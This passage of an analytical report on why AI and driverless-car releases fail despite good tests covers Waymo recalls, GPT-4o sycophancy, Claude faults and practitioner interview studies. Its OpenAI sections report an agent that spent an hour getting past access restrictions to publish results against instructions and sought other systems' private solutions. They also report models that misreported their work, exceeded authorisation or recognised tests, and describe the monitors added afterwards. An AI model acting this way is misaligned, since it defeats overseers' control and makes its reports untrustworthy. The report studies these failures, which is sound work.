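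Failures on freeways were harder to fix. Waymo began offering freeway rides in 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In some cases the software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, and in others it had not recognised the construction zone.

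Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, changed the software and resumed freeway service on 25 June. The update made cars better at recognising construction zones and slowed them down when they might be in one. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another construction zone in the Bay Area. A day later, one of the company's cars tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a freeway. California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

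Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States and filed two more recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem for which Waymo had no fix yet. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer.

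The company says nobody was hurt in the incidents in closed freeway lanes. But it had twice judged a fix good enough to resume driving, and similar failures followed within about a month the first time and just over four months the second. Each fix may have worked on the cases that led to it. The cars in Phoenix missed signs at ramps, whereas some of those in the Bay Area drove between cones to avoid something else, which a test built from the Phoenix incidents would not have covered.

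### How far release city by city limited the damage

Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo enters new cities in stages, beginning with trials on closed courses and then testing on public roads. This limits the harm from problems specific to a new place, such as unfamiliar road layouts, but does much less to limit the harm from a fault in new software that goes to every city. The school-bus regression affected Austin and Atlanta in the same autumn, although Waymo had entered each city separately.

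Trying the August version on a small part of the fleet might not have revealed the fault either. Waymo received 12 citations in about seven weeks with a fleet of 3,067 cars, or roughly one per 1,800 car-weeks. At that rate, a four-week trial on 5% of the fleet would have had about a 70% chance of producing no citations. Not every violation leads to a citation, so staff would have been more likely to find the fault if they had reviewed every encounter with a school bus during the trial.

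Limits by type of road were more useful. Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 markets, and when the construction-zone failures began, it could suspend those rides while its cars kept working on ordinary streets. But fixing a problem found in one city protected the others only if Waymo identified all its causes. Waymo had four weeks' warning from the April failures in Phoenix, but its first response did not prevent the failures in the Bay Area.

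Regulators can also limit service by area or by road type. By August the DMV had approved Waymo's expansion into more parts of the state, according to a letter from the California Public Utilities Commission (2026). In November the DMV instead restricted Waymo by road type, but still allowed it to drive on surface streets.

Zillow had also expanded city by city, but this gave it little protection against a nationwide change in house prices. It owned thousands of houses by the time it stopped buying, whereas Waymo could take its whole fleet off the freeways without selling any cars.

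## Case reports: language models and agents

The school-bus fault in Waymo's software affected about 3,000 cars. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o went out within two days to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can change it for everyone almost at once and usually restore the old version about as fast. How long a fault lasts therefore depends mainly on how long the company takes to find it.

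### The GPT-4o update

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in training a chat model. The model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight the company gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

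For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving the model's memory of users and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' own good.

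A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering answer 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight w and the ratings have weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by

[w × 1.0 + (1 − w) × 0.6] − [w × 0.7 + (1 − w) × 0.9] = 0.3 × (2w − 1)

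With w at 70%, the honest answer leads the flattering one by 0.12. A change that takes ten points off w reduces the lead to 0.06, so training still favours honesty, and a developer who tried that change alone would have found nothing wrong. Three such changes together bring w down to 40%, and the flattering answer then leads by 0.06.

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, including those of behaviour, and users in its A/B test seemed to like the model. But none of the tests OpenAI ran before launches tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

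The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. It relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also trained the new version to earn, so the new version could be expected to score well whether or not its answers served users well. In its first account, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A user may like being told to quit their job and rate the answer highly, then regret quitting a month later.

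Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update, which had good scores, despite a few colleagues' doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The launch fits the definition of a premature release, mainly because OpenAI gave the model to everyone without testing for a risk its staff already knew about. The testers' doubts are weaker grounds for criticism than they seem in hindsight, because they were vague and OpenAI has not said how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well.

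OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company quickly reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

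Afterwards OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and would sometimes try new versions on volunteers first. It also committed to letting behaviour problems block a launch even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions.

### Three server faults at Anthropic, 2025

Users can get worse answers from a model that hasn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes overlapping faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025.

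The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 were misrouted to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers caused many more requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 were affected. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one, so some users had far more trouble than others.

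About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A fault in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who made 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on some servers. A language model writes by giving every possible next word or word fragment a probability and choosing among the likely ones. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to a word or fragment that made no sense. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some programmers got code with obvious errors.

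The third fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers had found that the most likely next word sometimes dropped out of consideration, and had added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code that chooses words and removed the workaround, because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely words. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on unrelated details such as which operations had run before it, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

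Anthropic normally runs standard tests and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model, and releases a change to a small group first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so an error in the middle of an answer may not change the score. The evaluations were also noisy. Each fault had different symptoms on different types of hardware, which made users' complaints look unrelated. Engineers often couldn't examine the conversations that had gone wrong, because privacy rules restricted their access to conversations that users had not reported.

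A rough calculation shows that a test could have revealed little at first. Suppose misdirection turned a right answer into a wrong one for half of the affected requests. With 0.8% of requests affected, accuracy would fall by 0.4 percentage points, less than half the standard error of a 1,000-question test at 90% accuracy. With 16% affected, accuracy would fall by 8 points, which the same test would almost certainly detect, but only if its questions reached the model by the same route as users' requests. After the incident, Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems to catch such faults, which suggests that its regular tests had not covered them.

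Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation late in the month. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but its engineers didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's change to the servers. By 12 September, the company had identified the causes and taken measures against each, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

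### Three changes to Claude Code, 2026

Claude Code's users complained again in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product built around the models. The changes did not affect companies that sent requests directly to the models from their own software.

The first was a deliberate compromise between capability and speed. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons before it acts. With the default at "high", the program sometimes took so long that it seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests suggested that "medium" would make the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic changed the default on 4 March and told users why. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the new default,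 and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

The tests seem to have measured the loss of quality roughly correctly. Anthropic wrongly assumed that users would accept that loss in return for speed. A test of the model's abilities can't show whether users will accept it, but an A/B test of the two defaults might have, if it had run long enough for people to encounter difficult tasks.

The second change, introduced on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code keeps a record of its reasoning as it works, which it can consult later to see why it made an edit. Anthropic meant the change to delete older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the bug made it delete reasoning at every later step of the session as well. The agent had less and less record of its reasoning, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also caused separate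 complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly, because the deletions made the system reprocess text it would normally have kept ready.

The faulty code passed reviews by people and by software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Companies rely on staff use, often called dogfooding, to find faults that formal tests miss. Here it failed for three reasons:

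- Many staff used a version meant for testing new features, not the one customers had. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce.
- An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed it even when they tested the public version.
- The bug appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle for over an hour. A tester who opens a new session for every check will never meet it.

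Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. Anthropic wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers have. Using the same version addresses the first reason but not the second, because the bug had stayed hidden in the public version too.

Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, in code already known to be faulty. To judge whether such reviews are worth running on every change, a developer would also need to know how often the model reports bugs that don't exist.

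The third change was an instruction in Claude Code's system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic released the instruction with the new model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

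The original tests may have been too small as well as too narrow, because reliably detecting a drop of that size can take well over a thousand questions. But running more tests makes it more likely that some results will look bad by luck. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Luck is a less likely explanation here because both models did worse.

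The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. The company had promised more sensitive evaluations after faults in its servers in 2025, but an evaluation that sends questions straight to a model would not run the part of Claude Code that stores and deletes the model's reasoning.

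### An agent that worked for longer than its tests

Agents can also fail because they work on real tasks for much longer than on test tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some of its staff access and monitored the model. The model took unwanted actions that the tests before deployment had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

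In one case, the model had instructions to report its results only on an internal channel, but it also published them on a public website, as the general instructions for its task asked participants to do. OpenAI had restricted the model's outside access, and the model took about an hour to get past the restriction. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work, so a rollback could not have undone the release.

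In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. OpenAI says that each step in a sequence of actions can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the result. Checking actions one at a time can therefore miss the problem, as can a test that ends after a few actions.

A simple model shows how much the length of a test matters. If an agent has the same chance h of overstepping its limits in every hour, its chance of doing so at least once in T hours is

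1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

Suppose a developer runs 300 one-hour tests and sees no failure. By the rule of three, the hourly failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, the agent would overstep in 21% of 24-hour tasks and 63% of 100-hour tasks.

The real situation may be worse, because the risk can rise as a task goes on. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. If an agent starts to forget a restriction only after ten hours, one-hour tests will never reveal it. Full-length testing takes much more agent time, however. Three hundred tests of 100 hours each would take 30,000 hours, although many agents could run at the same time.

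OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards over the next several weeks.

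The replay is moderate evidence that the safeguards work on the kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about, but much weaker evidence that they work on new kinds. Waymo's repairs to its freeway driving also failed to prevent new kinds of failure.

Releasing this model to a limited group under monitoring was not clearly premature, because OpenAI's precautions reflected the limits of its tests. The same test results would have been far from enough to justify a public release. But even the limited release had some effect outside the company, because an agent with access to other systems can affect people who never chose to use it.

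### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from the public. The company had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called that model the most capable it had ever broadly deployed. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the company had decided not to.

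Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra than in its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without asking. This fault was connected with an improvement in completing tasks, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new version was less likely to stop before a task was complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope.

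OpenAI had good scores for GPT-4o but no test for the fault, and a few colleagues were uneasy. For GPT-6.1 Astra, it had tests of the behaviour that mattered and a previous version to compare with, and it cancelled the launch because of a bad result. That is consistent with its 2025 promise that behaviour problems could block a release. One cancellation can't show how reliably the company keeps that promise, especially as it came at a time of public concern about its agents. A few days earlier, OpenAI had halted some training and testing after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions.

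Because the model never reached users, nobody can check from later events whether the cancellation was right. Outsiders also have little information about the tests. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli supported the decision and compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information doesn't indicate how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, who works on AI governance at Oxford, also welcomed the decision but said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process.

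OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after the cancellation became public. The model's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

The successor has a related weakness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes the card's main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for cancelling GPT-6.1. Because these comparisons are with GPT-6, they don't show how much of the problem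 OpenAI had fixed since GPT-6.1.

OpenAI knew about this weakness and disclosed it, so people can reasonably criticise the decision to accept it without calling the release premature. A second finding casts more doubt on the tests themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of evaluation awareness, or recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves better under test than in use can match its predecessor's score and still be worse in production. thezvi concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That goes further than the evidence, because recognising a test doesn't always change how a model behaves, but the scores do deserve less weight.

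Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause, so a developer needs evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the best such evidence will come from its behaviour in use.

### The cases compared

The table below compares these cases with the forecasts, house purchases and driverless cars. It classifies each by why the test results were misleading: too few examples, test data that differed from production data, the wrong measure, reuse of the same data, or a tested system that differed from the one in use. Some classifications are uncertain because developers rarely publish their tests. "At most" means that only the date of the repair is known, and the developer must have found the fault by then.

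| Case | How the test results misled | Who noticed | Days to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends, overestimates from 2011 | Different data; search terms picked from millions of candidates | The journal *Nature* | About 550 |
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Different data | Zillow | About 120, from the end of the quarter with the unexpected gain to closure |
| Cruise, dragging after a collision, 2023 | Probably different data | Evident from the collision | Unknown |
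| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Probably too few examples of a rare situation | Waymo's monitoring; news media | About 16 to 46 |
| Waymo, remote assistant's wrong answer, 2026 | Different system | Unclear | A single event |
| Waymo, flooded roads, 2026 | Probably different data | Waymo | Up to about 1,500 |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Different data | Waymo, then California's DMV | 133, from the return to freeways in June to the next known failure |
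| GPT-4o, sycophancy, 2025 | Wrong measure | OpenAI, partly from users' feedback | 3 |
| Claude, requests sent to wrong servers, 2025 | Different system | Users | At most 30 |
| Claude, stray characters, 2025 | Different system | Users | At most 8 |
| Claude, faulty choice of words, 2025 | Different system | Anthropic, then users | At most 10 for one model, 18 for another |
| Claude Code, lower effort, 2026 | Wrong measure | Users | At most 34 |
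| Claude Code, deleted reasoning, 2026 | Different system | Users | At most 15 |
| Claude Code, length limit, 2026 | Different data, from too narrow a set of tests | Anthropic, after users' complaints | 4 |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Different data, from tests that were too short | OpenAI's monitoring of staff use | Not published |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | They did not | OpenAI's internal tests | Before release |

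This section omits two of Waymo's recalls, one for gates and one for traffic directed by an officer, because too little is public about why testing did not detect the faults.

Most of the language-model faults came to light within weeks because many people were using the models every day and the symptoms were easy to see. Less obvious faults can take longer to find. People will report Chinese characters in an English answer, but a user who gets slightly worse medical advice has no way of knowing it. Google's flu estimates stayed wrong for far longer because nobody at the company acted on the weekly official figures.

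### Limits of case reports

The table contains fifteen failures and one cancelled release, but no releases that went well, so it can't show how often good test results are followed by a failure. The rate would be 30% if the fifteen failures came from 50 releases with good test results, but 1% if they came from 1,500.

Developers occasionally disclose how many updates they have released. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch a year earlier. If the withdrawn update was one of the five, the failure rate was 20%, but with so few updates the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The other four may also have had faults that nobody noticed or that OpenAI chose to tolerate.

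Because these cases don't include successful releases, it is also hard to learn from them which warning signs matter. In several cases, a developer made a seemingly minor change or relied on too narrow a test. Developers probably do the same before many releases that cause no trouble. To find out whether a warning sign predicts failure, researchers would have to compare how often it appears before failed releases and before successful ones.

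The failures that companies explain publicly are also atypical, because companies are more likely to explain a fault that many users complained about than one they repaired quietly. Anthropic said in its account of the 2025 faults that it doesn't normally share so much technical detail, and did so because of their scope and complexity. Undetected faults don't appear at all, so the detection times in the table are probably shorter than those for faults in general.

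Most of what is known about the language-model cases comes from the companies responsible. Car makers must file safety recalls with a federal regulator, which can open its own investigation, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to publish about these incidents. OpenAI didn't mention testers' doubts in its first account of the GPT-4o update, but disclosed them a few days later in a longer account.

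Outsiders usually can't verify the causes a company gives. OpenAI described its explanation of the sycophancy as an early assessment. Anthropic believes its third server fault may have affected Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce the fault on that model and reversed the change as a precaution.

Motives are even harder to check. InfoQ (2026) quotes a reader who suspected that Anthropic deleted old reasoning from Claude Code's sessions to save money rather than, as it had said, to shorten waiting times. Anthropic did mention a saving as well as speed, but described it as a saving for users. Only the company's internal records could settle this. Anthropic's admission that several layers of testing missed the bug is easier to believe, because a company has little reason to invent its own failure.

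## What practitioners say about testing and release

Companies repair some faults without making them public, but their engineers may describe these faults to a researcher who promises not to name the company. Researchers can also interview people whose releases went well, who are left out of case reports. But the researcher usually has to take the engineer's word for what happened.

### Eighteen engineers on testing, release and repair

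For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers responsible for production models in fields ranging from driverless cars to banking. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022 and lasted 45 to 75 minutes. A later paper on the same interviews, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), marks which engineers made each point, so readers can count them. These counts are minimums because the questions were open-ended, and an engineer may have used a practice without mentioning it.

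Ten of the 18 practitioners described releasing new versions in stages, with engineers reviewing the results before each next stage. Three said that improvements tend to shrink at later stages, and one of them therefore pursued only the ideas with the largest gains in the first tests. Another said that a full staged release could take several months.

Ten engineers described updating their test sets to keep up with production. At one small company, three people met every week to review the model's failed predictions, and analysts then collected similar examples for later tests.

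When a model failed in use, engineers often added a rule around it instead of retraining it. One model kept missing the name of Egypt's president because the name has many spellings. The engineer added a rule that recognised similar spellings, since relabelling the training data would have taken far more work. With such rules in place, testing the model alone no longer tests what users get. The rules also accumulate, and another engineer thought it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved. That caution seems reasonable, given that one of Anthropic's server faults in 2025 appeared after engineers removed an old workaround.

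Teams found some faults only after release. Four engineers described data leakage, which teams typically discovered once the model had made several wrong predictions. Six said that the correct answers for live predictions arrived late. One, who worked in finance, waited at least two weeks for them and sometimes never got them, so a model could fail for two weeks before anyone knew.

A manager working on driverless cars described a bug that no test would have caught. Someone had swapped two variables in the training code, but the model still had high training accuracy, and the team found the mistake only because a colleague read the code closely. Six of the 18 people interviewed, all engineers, said that chasing bugs like this had made them almost paranoid when they tested models offline. All 18 interviewees had at least five years' experience, so the interviews can't show whether beginners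 are as wary.

### Data problems that surface late

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 53 people in India, the United States and four African countries, held between May and July 2020. All of them worked on uses of AI where errors can do serious harm, such as health care, farming and road safety. The researchers, who worked at Google, looked for "data cascades", in which a problem with the data causes more problems later. They found at least one in the accounts of 92% of the participants, and two or more in 45%.

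The most common kind of problem, which 55% of participants reported, arose when a model trained on clean data was used in messy physical conditions. Models for detecting eye disease failed in production because of specks of dust on the images. A system for detecting traffic violations could fail if the weather moved a camera slightly. These problems took the longest to appear, sometimes two or three years, and almost always appeared in production.

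Other problems came from a lack of expert knowledge. One Indian team built a model to predict where poachers would strike, and learned only from the patrollers who used it that the data left out most attacks. The predictions could have drawn patrols away from places that needed them. Participants often assumed that their data were representative and consulted experts only after the model failed.

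The 92% is a share of people, and the share of models with such problems could be much lower. If each model had an independent 20% chance of a data cascade, someone who had worked on ten models would have an 89% chance of having seen at least one. The 92% also includes problems that only wasted the team's time, such as having to discard a dataset before release.

### Failed projects and failed releases

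For a 2024 report, RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers with at least five years' experience about why AI projects fail. The first of the five root causes it identified was that people in the business often misunderstand or miscommunicate the problem they want AI to solve. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* explains that managers may lack technical knowledge while the data team doesn't know enough about the business. The team can then build a model that does well on its own tests but misses what the business needs by enough to be useless.

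The Tom's Hardware article *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* attributes that figure to RAND's research, but RAND was citing other people's estimates. Its 65 interviews about causes could not have produced a failure rate. The figure is also weak evidence about premature release, because a project can fail without reaching users. Shankar and colleagues call a similar claim, that 90% of models never reach production, misguided. Teams try many versions and release only the best, so a high rate of discarded models may reflect careful selection.

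### How teams test language models and agents

A company that builds a product on a language model usually rents the model from another company and writes its own instructions, document search and user interface. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who worked on such products between February and May 2025. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 consulted experts in the subject, 13 used automated tests and 12 began with informal "vibe checks". Six consulted public benchmarks or rankings when choosing a model, but none used a large benchmark suite to test the finished product.

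A vibe check can be fairly methodical. One designer of a writing assistant gave it the same kind of prompt for many fictional characters and recorded a mark out of ten in a spreadsheet for whether each answer sounded like a real person. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that testing language models requires such judgements, because a question can have many good answers and users disagree about which is best. Such judgements may be necessary, but one person's marks have no known margin of error, and another person might rank versions of the assistant differently.

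Larger companies have similar difficulties. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study at Microsoft based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. In that study, only 36% of teams had proper ways to evaluate their language-model products, and 47% chose their measures ad hoc.

The fullest study of agents is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in production or in pilot use with real users. They also received 306 survey responses, 86 of them about agents at one of those stages. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected answers) and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Building a benchmark could take months, because many tasks needed experts to write the answers.

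Survey respondents could skip questions, and only 31 answered the one about how they checked their agents' outputs. Of those, 74% said that people checked the outputs, 52% used another language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Even if the 31 had been a random sample, the true share that relied on human checks could be between about 55% and 88%. The interviews support the general pattern, since every team that used a language model as a judge also had people review some of its decisions.

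*AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of companies with AI products, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. At 70% of them, developers did the testing as a side task, and only 19% had dedicated testers. About 26% had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product. The published percentages all match whole numbers of companies out of 27, which suggests a small sample.

### What stops a release

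Eight of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed said their teams agreed on a business measure with coworkers before a model's first release. At one company, a new version went to all users only if it led significantly more people to subscribe. Such a rule is clear and hard to dispute, but it can't stop the release of a model with a fault that users enjoy, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

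Teams with language-model products often had no rule for acting on bad scores. One interviewee's team measured whether the product's answers agreed with the customer's documents. She asked the team what they would do if the score was 0.5, and the best answer she got was that they would watch for trends. When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered.

Seventeen of the 19 people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had trouble turning test results into improvements. A team can't tell from a low score whether the fault lies in the model, its instructions or the document search, and each can need its own tests. But the team can delay a release without knowing the cause, as long as it has decided beforehand what score is too low.

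Developers of agents often restricted what the agent could do instead of waiting for better test results. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of 60 agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One team's agent could investigate faults in a live system and write reports for engineers, but couldn't change the system. Such limits reduce the harm a mistake can do, but they depend on the person who checks, who can also be wrong, as when Waymo's remote assistant gave the wrong answer about a school bus.

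These figures describe 2025, and Pan and colleagues caution against treating them as fixed rates. By 2026 OpenAI was giving staff a model that worked alone for very long periods, so checking it every ten steps would defeat the purpose.

### Who takes part and what they remember

Most of the researchers found at least some participants through their own contacts. Shankar and colleagues noticed that this gave them too many people from large firms in the western United States, so they advertised online and sought out smaller companies. Pan and colleagues note that some companies' policies kept teams from taking part. Their case studies include only agents that had reached users, so the studies can't show whether abandoned agents had been tested differently.

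Studies of practitioners still use small samples. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of how teams turn prototypes into products, interviewed 13 people in Europe. Its pilot interviews showed that people understand "deployment" differently, so two engineers who say they test "before deployment" may mean different stages.

Because of hindsight bias, an engineer whose model failed may remember having more doubts before release than they really did. People may also blame a deadline or a manager rather than their own judgement, and may not mention failures that would embarrass them or their employer. RAND's report has a chapter on "leadership-driven failures", but its interviewees were data scientists and engineers, and executives might have explained the same failures differently.

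Watching people at work avoids some of these problems because observers can record what people say at the time. Stanford HAI's *Why corporate AI projects succeed or fail* describes research in which observers followed developers at a fashion company from October 2019 to December 2023. Such research takes years, and this study covered only one company.

### Three explanations for an overconfident release

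Developers may release a model too early because they sincerely overestimate it, because they have doubts but give in to a deadline or to fear of a competitor, or because nobody is responsible for asking whether it is ready. In each case, outsiders see a model that does well in tests and then fails in use. The cases differ in what the developers would have predicted if asked privately on the day of release. In the first, they would have expected the model to do better than it did. In the second, their prediction would have been about right, and in the third, nobody had made one.

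None of these interview studies and surveys compared developers' predictions of how a model would perform in production with how it did perform, so they do not show whether developers generally overestimate their models. *AlphaEval* included a question about companies' confidence in their model updates, but readers cannot judge whether that confidence was excessive without knowing how the updates performed.

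The interviews contain many sincere mistakes. Engineers who discovered data leakage after release had believed a test score that was too high, and the team with the poaching model had thought its data were adequate. But interviewers ask about problems, so they hear less about models that did better than expected. The experienced engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed also seem to have distrusted their offline results. The title of the 2024 paper comes from one engineer's remark that his team had no good idea how a model would behave in production until it got there.

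Sambasivan and colleagues report that participants often rushed because they wanted to publish, reach the market quickly and stand out from competitors. Some artificially raised a model's accuracy to release it sooner, and struggled with the ethics of doing so. These people can't have believed the scores they presented. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues said that when testers reported a problem late in development, everyone's response was to release the product and deal with the problem later.

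A manager of a driverless-car team said that the team's most important measure of performance was how fast it ran experiments. Fast experiments can help a team reject bad ideas early, so they are a risk mainly when the team also shortens its checks before release.

The third explanation has the broadest support because it rests on reports of how companies work as well as on people's accounts of their motives. Many companies in *AlphaEval*'s survey had no testers or no criteria, and one of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees said that some teams launched without any evaluation. In many companies, then, no one has the time or the authority to insist on finding out whether a model is ready. These arrangements don't prove that a particular release was premature, since a developer who tests as a side task may still test well.

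More than one explanation can apply at once. If nobody has set a minimum score, a team under pressure can see a bad result and decide it is good enough, and may come to believe it. OpenAI's decision to launch GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts could fit either of the first two explanations, because the company has not published what its managers expected.

A study could distinguish between overconfidence, pressure to release and a failure to estimate performance at all by asking engineers, privately and before each release, to forecast the model's accuracy in production with an 80% range, as *OWE-Bench* asked AI agents to forecast their own scores. If the results fall below those ranges far too often, the engineers are overestimating their models. If the ranges are accurate but managers release models with poor forecasts anyway, pressure is the likelier cause. If nobody on the team can give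 a range, the company is releasing a model without anyone having estimated how it will do. Careful companies would probably be the most willing to take part, so the study might understate the problem elsewhere.

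## Predictions made before release and checked afterwards

A developer that records a forecast before a release can later compare it with the outcome without relying on memory. The comparison also covers releases that went well, which case reports leave out. Web companies have long been able to make such comparisons because they test thousands of changes on live users. OpenAI has recently begun to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

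### Offline gains and business results

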